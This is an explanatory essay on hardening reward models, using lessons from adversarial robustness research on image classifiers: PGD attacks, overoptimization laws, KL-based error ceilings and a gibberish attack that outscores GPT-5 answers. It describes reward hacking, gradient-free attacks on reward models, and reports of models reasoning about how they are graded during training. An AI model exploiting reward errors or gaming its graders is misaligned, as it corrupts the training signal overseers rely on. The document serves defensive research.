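# What classifier adversarial robustness research predicts for hardening reward models

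## How classifiers and reward models are fooled

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on judgments by people or another AI model about which of two responses is better. They then use it to train a language model by reinforcement learning (RL). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the model it starts from the reference policy.

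A reward model's score stands in for the gold reward, a judgment that is too slow or expensive to collect for every response. The score and the gold reward sometimes disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, human judges chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in the test chose it only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on those scores would tend to push it toward long summaries whether or not length helps. A kind of response that scores highly without being good is called an exploit, and hardening a reward model means changing it so that exploits become rarer or harder to find.

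Image classifiers had a related problem earlier. Researchers have known since 2013 how to build images that make an accurate classifier fail, and they have been trying to train classifiers that resist such images ever since. Much of what they learned is about defenses that failed. If those lessons carry over to reward models, they will be useful to anyone about to try similar defenses there.

### Adversarial examples

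The starting point is a search problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a classifier f labeled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on label l. This found a suitable r for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

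On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, optimized changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. As a control, Gaussian noise about five times that size caused errors on only 5% of the images. Some of the optimized examples also fooled other networks, an effect called transfer. These included networks trained on entirely different images, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

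Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why the noise had so little effect. They limited the attacker to changes η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel may move by more than ε. The images within that distance of the original form a norm ball around it, and an attacker who must stay inside is norm-bounded. Suppose the classifier's score is linear, wᵀx, with one weight per pixel value. The change shifts the score by wᵀη, which is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score then moves by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed.

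A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each value can move by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), a change that is hard to see.

- The best attack shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 47.
- If a coin flip decides the direction of each pixel, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.12.

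The attacker's change has 388 times the effect of random noise, even though both move every pixel by the same amount. If the classifier needed a shift of 5 to change its answer, the attacker could cause it by moving each pixel about a tenth of the allowed amount. A tester using random noise would need a draw about forty standard deviations from the mean. A test without optimization will therefore miss this failure, because optimization causes it.

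Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the network's loss J with respect to the image:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. One such step, with ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, fooled a network on 89.4% of the images. Training the network on randomly perturbed images barely helped. Depending on the kind of noise, the error rate under attack was 86.2% or 90.4%.

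### Adversarial training

Training on the attacks themselves did help. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed freshly generated adversarial examples into the training data, the error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. They first fix a threat model, a set S of changes that the attacker may make, and then solve

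min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and the average E runs over the training data. The inner maximization is the attack: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimization is training: choose parameters that keep even that worst loss small. If the outer problem reached a loss near zero, no attack within S could succeed, whatever its method.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α:

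xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the norm ball back to its edge. Each training step starts from a point in the ball around an image, takes several PGD steps, and updates the network on the result with the image's original label. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

PGD is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would not find points with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 result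 was a record for so broad a set of attacks, but the network still mislabeled more than half of the attacked photographs.

Adversarial training depends on being able to label adversarial examples without human help. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as a form of active learning in which a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeler. The rule is safe for images because a change of 8/255 per pixel does not turn a cat into a dog. Text has no comparable rule, since one added sentence can turn a good answer into a bad one.

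### Reward models and overoptimization

A reward model learns from pairs. Given a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used is

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Behind it stands the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 2 means about 88%. The loss pushes on scores only for the pairs in the dataset. Everywhere else the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

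In RL the policy π then receives this reward for a response y:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has drifted. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

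How much protection this gives depends on β. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this policy as an idealized version of RL. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, and all other responses score about the same. If the exploit scores 7β higher than the others, the optimal policy still produces it less than once in nine hundred responses. If it scores 14β higher, it makes up about half of the optimal policy's responses. A large enough error in the reward model can therefore make even a very rare exploit common.

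Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, with optimization ranging from light to heavy, and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Overoptimization means training a policy past the point where a higher score brings a higher gold reward.

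Human labels were too expensive for mapping this in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized against the small models in two ways. One was RL, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Because the gold model could score everything, they could plot the true result against the drift. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

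best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). In both formulas the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For RL the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test: they fitted it on data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

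Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward of policies trained against them held up longer. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Adding a KL penalty to the RL runs worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

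Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Independent noise in the score would not explain the fall. If the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, then choosing high-scoring responses selects partly for noise. The gold reward still rises, but only by a fraction of the rise in score, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). Gao and colleagues did not think their policies could manipulate the reward model on purpose. The classifier literature uses "adversarial" in a weaker sense that doesn't require purpose, since PGD has none. With both classifiers and reward models, an optimizer climbs a learned function into regions where the function is wrong.

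More preference data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. Plain log M fits the smallest model's results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They also proved an upper limit of the √log M form in a simplified setting, assuming that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about their rewards. Adversarial training violates that assumption because it sends labelers the responses on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Aouad and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the best gold reward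 grow faster, and they list adaptive data collection as future work.

### How the two problems came together

Soon after adversarial training was introduced, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, noted that a reward function learned by a neural network could be open to the same attacks as a classifier. It described an RL agent as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" and suggested adversarial training as one remedy, but cautioned that adversarial inputs are only one form of reward hacking. For instance, an agent that tampers with the sensor behind its reward can succeed even if the reward model has no flaws.

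In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the suggestion into a procedure. They proposed training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, having the user review what the agents find, and adding the reviewed cases to the feedback data. One reason was an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more reward while its game score collapsed. But every discovered failure needs a human judgment, so they warned that even if adversarial training works, it "might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits". Reward models lack the label rule that lets a classifier's defender generate millions of labeled attacks using only computation.

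Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) restated the case from the robustness side in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wrote that a network set to maximize a learned utility function would have an incentive to find errors in that function, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples, and they called for regularly testing learned rewards for loopholes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) added that such an optimizer need not keep its changes to an input within a small norm bound. This is one of several ways a policy differs from the attacker in the classifier work.

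*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, presents the most pessimistic version of this argument. It considers alignment schemes in which a helper model oversees a main model. FAR.AI argued that when the helper's output is the training signal, exploiting the helper is "part of the training objective of the main system", and subjectively rated the risk as high for RL on a learned reward model. It expected helpers to remain exploitable because a decade of work on image classifiers had brought only modest progress, and because models that were strong at a task had not become robust either. FAR.AI's own researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The evidence that models can be exploited is strong, but the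 inference that ordinary RL will therefore fail is weaker and disputed. The Go adversary came from a search dedicated to beating one opponent, and FAR.AI conceded that the adversary in practice might be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

Anyone who has to harden a reward model, or to judge one that a developer calls hardened, therefore faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What can the policy change, what does it know about the reward model, and what limits its search?
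2. Which patterns in the preference data will the reward model pick up that a policy can fake?
3. Which adversarial examples should go into training, and who labels them?
4. How long should adversarial training continue, and what measurement says when to stop?
5. How hard must a tester who knows the defense try to break it before a failure to break it counts as evidence?
6. During RL, how far can the policy safely drift from the reference policy, and what should happen when it finds a new exploit?

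## How an RL policy differs from a norm-bounded attacker

Researchers who harden image classifiers usually assume a norm-bounded attacker. That assumption doesn't fit a reward model, because a policy writes a whole response to each prompt and doesn't have to stay close to an existing text. Many RL setups instead limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. How much a policy can exploit a reward model within that limit is partly a mathematical question.

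### Attackers without a norm bound

Most real attackers of image classifiers aren't limited to small changes either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defenses assumed a norm-bounded attacker. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker's changes would have to be invisible, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

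Gilmer and colleagues proposed describing attackers by their goal, their knowledge and the inputs they may submit. They also asked who moves first, which matters once developers retrain a reward model during RL. The permitted inputs range from undetectable changes, through changes that keep the content recognizable, to any input at all. An RL policy is close to the last case. Although the prompt is fixed, a run without a KL penalty doesn't otherwise restrict the response.

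*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) introduces a contest for attackers of this kind. The defender submits a model that labels any image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers receive the model's code and weights and may submit any image that human judges unanimously agree is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. A single confident mistake breaks the defense, and the first defense to survive for 90 days wins the main prize. People have to label every attack, as they do with exploits of a reward model, so each team may submit only ten a day.

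The contest also lets a defense abstain on any attacked image, as long as it labels 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. A reward model can do something similar by giving low scores to unfamiliar responses. The policy then gains nothing by moving toward unfamiliar text, though it misses some good answers that are unusual.

The contest excludes disputed images, but disputes are harder to handle when testing a reward model. People often disagree about which of two decent answers is better, so almost any response could count as slightly overrated. The threat model therefore has to specify how far a response's score must exceed its gold reward before it counts as an exploit.

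### Where the two attackers differ

| | Norm-bounded attacker | RL policy | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Distance from one given input | KL divergence from the reference policy, if anything | Harder: no nearby input supplies a label |
| Aim | A wrong label | A high score | Easier: part of the rise in score can be real improvement |
| Access | The classifier's gradients | Scores of its own responses | Easier: each query reveals less |
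| Scope | A separate search for each input | One set of weights for all prompts | Mixed: isolated errors do little harm, but a general exploit spreads |
| Direction | Any error | Overestimates only | Easier: the policy can't exploit underestimates |

The difference in aim is probably the one that helps the defender most. An attacker who wants a photograph of a cat misclassified gains nothing by making it look more like a cat, but an RL policy gains from anything that raises the reward model's score, including a better answer. If better answers are easier to find than exploits, RL will mostly find better answers, at least at first.

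The defender also benefits from the policy's limited access to the reward model. A PGD attacker learns from one gradient computation which direction to move each of an image's 150,528 pixel values. An RL policy gets one number for a whole response, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* classes as gray-box access, meaning the attacker can query the model but can't see its weights. But a run that scores 512 responses per step collects about half a million scores in a thousand steps. And since the policy never uses the reward model's gradients, a defense that works by hiding them gives no protection in RL.

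The policy may learn about its grader from more than scores. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that OpenAI models, starting with o3, reasoned increasingly about how they were being graded or overseen during some RL training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) confirms the increase for o3's relatives but reports a lower rate in the newer GPT-5.5 than in the late o3 checkpoint.

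PGD starts a new search on every image, so robust accuracy counts each image's weak spot separately. An RL policy stores what it learns in weights it uses for every prompt. If the reward model makes an error on one prompt in 100,000, exploiting it barely changes the average reward, and the policy may never learn to do so. An error that occurs on every prompt is more dangerous in RL than in the classifier setting, because reinforcing an exploit on one prompt makes it more likely on the others. Hardening should therefore start with the known exploits that work on the largest share of prompts.

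A classifier fails whether it calls a cat a dog or a dog a cat. A reward model can also err in either direction, by scoring a response too high or too low, but the policy exploits only the scores that are too high. If a good response scores too low, the policy produces it less often, which lowers quality somewhat but creates no falsely high reward to exploit. Whether a score is too high depends on the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to all of them changes no comparison between responses and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

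### How much error a KL limit allows

For a norm-bounded attacker on a linear classifier, the largest shift in the score is εmn, the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues. A policy with a KL limit has a corresponding formula. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response y to some prompt, meaning its score minus the gold reward. Shift the errors by a constant so that they average zero over the reference policy's responses. For any positive number t, define a comparison policy that reweights the reference policy π₀ toward responses with large errors:

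qₜ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(t · e(y)) / Z(t), where Z(t) = E₀[ exp(t · e) ]

E₀ is the average over the reference policy's responses. For any policy π, writing out the KL divergence between π and qₜ gives

KL(π ‖ qₜ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − t · E_π[e] + log Z(t)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging it, and writing k for the most that π may drift from π₀, gives a ceiling on the policy's mean error. The ceiling holds for every t, so the best choice of t gives the tightest one:

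largest mean error = inf over t > 0 of ( k + log E₀[ exp(t · e) ] ) / t

A policy reaches this ceiling if it equals qₜ, with t chosen so that the drift is exactly k. With many prompts, the logarithm is averaged over prompts. Mroueh (2024) used the same inequality in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to bound how far RL can raise a score.

If the error under the reference policy is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then log E₀[exp(t · e)] = t²/2. The expression to minimize becomes k/t + t/2, which has its minimum value of √(2k) at t = √(2k). With a budget of k = 8 nats, the largest mean error is therefore 4. The policy's average response could be overrated by an amount that only about 1 in 32,000 of the reference policy's responses would reach.

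Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how much 8 nats is. Mroueh showed that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that reaches 8 nats when n is about 8,100. The most overrated of 8,100 responses would be overrated by about 3.8 on average, close to the limit of 4.

In practice, RL raises the score less than its KL divergence allows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculated the highest mean score that any policy could reach at each KL divergence, for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to that limit on both tasks. PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The paper measured scores, not errors, but a policy that falls short of the highest possible score probably also falls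 short of the largest possible error.

The Gaussian ceiling grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the allowed error takes four times the divergence. Doubling ε, by contrast, doubles how far a norm-bounded attacker can shift a linear classifier's output. Longer responses don't raise the ceiling as long as k limits the KL divergence of the whole response. A developer who reports KL per token has to multiply by the response length before using the formula. For example, 0.008 nats per token over a thousand tokens is 8 nats.

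The ceiling on the gain in error also limits how much quality can fall, because the gain in gold reward equals the gain in score minus the gain in error. At k = 8, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the ceiling is 4. If the score has risen by 6, the gold reward has therefore risen by at least 2, but if the score has risen by only 3, the gold reward may have fallen by as much as 1. This bound holds however the errors relate to quality.

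The weak point is the assumption about rare errors. Suppose that one in a million of the reference policy's responses is an exploit that the reward model overrates by 10 points, and that the reward model is right about all the others. The error then has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the Gaussian formula gives a ceiling of 0.04. The true ceiling is 6.3. Raising an exploit's share of responses from q to α, and leaving the proportions among the others unchanged, costs

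α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

nats, and for q = 0.000001 a budget of 8 nats is enough to reach a share of 63%. A tester who estimated the standard deviation from ordinary responses would be wrong by a factor of more than 150.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption with a formula that predicts the optimal policy's gold reward from the proxy and gold scores of the reference policy's responses, so a developer could compare reward models without running RL. Fewer than a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough to predict the gold reward itself, though more were needed when the KL penalty was weak. But the estimate can only include exploits that occur in the sample, and a sample of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses.

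### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula gives no ceiling when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above s shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of s. The average of exp(t · e) is then infinite for every positive t, and so is the largest mean error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any chosen mean reward, some policy reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If quality is light-tailed, such a policy is almost no better than the reference policy. Kwa et al. call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

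For example, suppose the probability of an error above s is 1/s³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their share to 1% adds about 0.15 nats of KL and pushes the mean error above 10. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses, but raising their share to one in ten thousand adds only 0.003 nats and pushes the mean error above 100. Larger errors are rarer to begin with, but a much smaller share of them is enough to raise the mean error further, so the total KL is lower.

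The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that RL would find one. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that these policies are one family among many high-scoring ones, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will not be sampled in any realistic run unless training has already raised its probability.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. A text of limited length has finitely many possible forms, so no reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. They therefore checked whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range that occurs. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. So did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens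 were ambiguous.

Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the study also used a gradient-guided method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own texts, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would drift 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise its mean score by only 0.026. With the same drift, it could instead keep only the best of every 630,000 responses.

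This is evidence that two reward models have light tails under one search method, and Kwa and colleagues said that stronger searches might find more. They also noted that a developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. A cap may not prevent exploitation, though, since the exploit in the one-in-a-million example was worth only 10 points and could still make up most of the policy's responses.

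### When the score includes real quality

The ceilings so far assume a policy that maximizes error. RL maximizes the score, which is quality plus error. Suppose quality and error are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The score then has variance 2, and the largest possible rise at k = 8 is √(2 × 2 × 8), or 5.66. Because the two variances are equal, half of that rise (2.83) is a real gain in quality and the other half is error.

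The policy ends up with less error than the 4 that a deliberate attacker could reach with the same budget, and its answers improve by 2.83 standard deviations. A norm-bounded attacker can only turn right answers into wrong ones, because the correct label is the same throughout the norm ball. A reward model with many errors can therefore still be useful for RL, while a classifier that fails on most attacked images is of little use against an attacker.

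Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward peak and then fall with more optimization. Kwa and colleagues thought this was probably because error and quality are not independent, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They allowed that the reward models in Gao's experiments might have had heavier tails.

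They gave an example of how little dependence it takes. Let quality be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The reward model's error is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 on responses with quality between −1 and 1, and zero on all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, because those are more common than responses of extreme quality. A policy's expected quality therefore never exceeds 1, however strictly it selects for the score.

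Stiennon and colleagues found a preference for long summaries, which could work this way if the reward model's largest errors fall on summaries longer than readers want. Weakening the KL penalty quickly makes the problem worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for the loss in gold reward in which each response's error e enters as exp(e/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Halving β therefore squares the factor by which the error multiplies a response's probability.

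The Gaussian example is thus a best case. It shows that a policy can improve while its errors grow, but before relying on it, a developer has to check that high-scoring responses with large errors aren't worse than the rest.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The most extreme errors found so far come from an attack that drops the KL limit. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained a language model as the attacker using GRPO, with the KL penalty set to zero and no gradients from the reward model, and placed a fixed scrambling step between the attacker's output and the reward model. One version replaced each token with another according to a random permutation of the vocabulary. In the other, the two models had different tokenizers, and the reward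 model's tokenizer decoded the attacker's token numbers into unrelated text. In both versions, the attacker's fluent answer reached the reward model as gibberish. The reward model scored the gibberish, and that score was the attacker's reward.

Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, and testing used 100 others, with eight responses to each. The table gives the mean scores and how often a response outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

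| Text | Mean score | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Permuted text before RL | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Text decoded with the other tokenizer, after RL | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Permuted text after RL | +43.8 | 100% |

One winning response answered a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog by repeating strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The attack also worked on a second reward model built on Qwen3, where gibberish averaged +16.9 and +14.8 in the two versions, compared with +8.1 for GPT-5's answers.

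These results show that a leading reward model can overrate worthless text by a wide margin, and that an attacker can find such text from scores alone. The text's unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain its high scores, since random tokens scored far below real answers. Similarly, optimized perturbations fool image classifiers where random noise fails. The attack also supports the worry about scope, because the attacker learned an exploit that works almost regardless of the prompt. It had never trained on the 100 test prompts, yet all 800 of its permuted responses outscored GPT-5's.

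Ordinary RL might never find this gibberish, because an ordinary policy has no scrambling step and would have to abandon the fluent text it starts from. A KL limit would also keep such responses rare, because they are very improbable under the initial policy. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −10 nats per token under a chat model. Zhang's gibberish is repetitive, which makes it easier to predict, so suppose that its log-probability is −1 nat per token. A response of 2,048 tokens then has a log-probability of −2,048 nats. With a KL limit of 8 nats, a policy could produce such responses about 0.4% of the time, which would raise its mean score by about 0.1 if its other responses scored as well as GPT-5's.

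With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the same figures imply that gibberish dominates the optimal policy only if its score advantage over GPT-5's answers, about 26 points, exceeds 2,048β, which requires β to be below about 0.013. The penalty per token is a guess, so this threshold could be several times higher or lower, but it suggests that even a small penalty makes a large difference to exploits of this kind. It makes much less difference to fluent exploits because, as shown earlier, one that occurs once in a million responses can dominate with an advantage of only 14β.

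Even without a penalty, starting from a fluent policy gives some protection against gibberish exploits. RL reinforces only responses that the policy produces, so the policy would need a path to gibberish along which the score keeps rising. Two of Zhang's measurements suggest that such a path is hard to find. Random tokens score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, so a policy that drifts into nonsense at random loses reward. And when Zhang and colleagues cut short the gibberish from the two-tokenizer attack, it earned only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, compared with more than +30 at the full 2,048, so a policy that produced most of the exploit would earn little reward for it. Neither measurement rules out a path through partly fluent text, which the experiment didn't explore.

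Some direct evidence also shows that ordinary optimization and a dedicated attack lead to different responses, even in readable text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the duration that gave the best results. Its responses met their criterion for a successful attack only about 8% of the time, against nearly 100% for a policy trained to attack. A threat model for ordinary RL should therefore specify the reference policy the attacker starts from, the prompts, the KL limit or penalty, and the number of responses the run will score. A worst-case test can drop the fluent start and the KL limit, but a failure in that test doesn't show that a normal run would find the same exploit.

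## Which features of the training data an exploit uses

A threat model describes what a policy can do but not which errors it will find, so a developer hardening a reward model has to guess where those errors are. Research on image classifiers suggests starting with the training data, because many adversarial examples exploit patterns in it that actually predict the label.

### Non-robust features

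Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers fail under attack partly because they have learned something true about their data that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

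E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data, but an adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since any useful feature lowers the loss.

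To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. The first keeps only robust features. They ran each training image through an adversarially trained classifier and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. Then they adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the training image's label. The features that the robust classifier uses still match this label, while everything else comes from the random image and doesn't. As a control, they repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary classifier.

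They then trained new classifiers and tested them on unaltered images and on images that an attacker could change by up to 0.25 in Euclidean distance.

| Training method and data | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary training, robust features only | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

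Changing only the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. Adversarial training still produced a much more robust classifier.

To make the second dataset, Ilyas and colleagues gave each image a target class, which was the one after its own in the list of classes. They used PGD to find a small change that made an ordinary classifier choose the target class, then labeled the altered image with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong, with every cat labeled "deer" and similar mistakes for every other class.

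A new classifier trained on these images got 43.7% of the original test images right, where guessing would get 10%. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have labeled real cats as deer, but it made this kind of mistake on only 16.2% of the test images. It had mostly learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned applied to real photographs. A version with random target classes reached 63.3%, but this is weaker evidence because with random labels PGD can also add a little robust information to the images.

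This also explains why an adversarial example made for one classifier can fool another. Two classifiers trained on similar data will learn similar patterns, so a change that reverses one of these patterns misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues altered the mislabeled images by attacking a network called ResNet-50, then trained five kinds of network on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from these changes.

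### Bugs and superposition

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use useful features at all. The attack fools one classifier f while keeping ten others, trained on the same data, at the correct answer. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where t is the target class and y the true one. These examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But they made a newly trained classifier choose the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabeled-data experiment with them, the new classifier got 2.5% of the original test images right and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. The changes contained nothing worth learning, so it had learned from the visible content instead.

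Nakkiran also produced a bug from label noise. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can classify these images correctly even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after pixel changes of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Preference data are noisy too, so a reward model that fits every comparison may acquire similar flaws.

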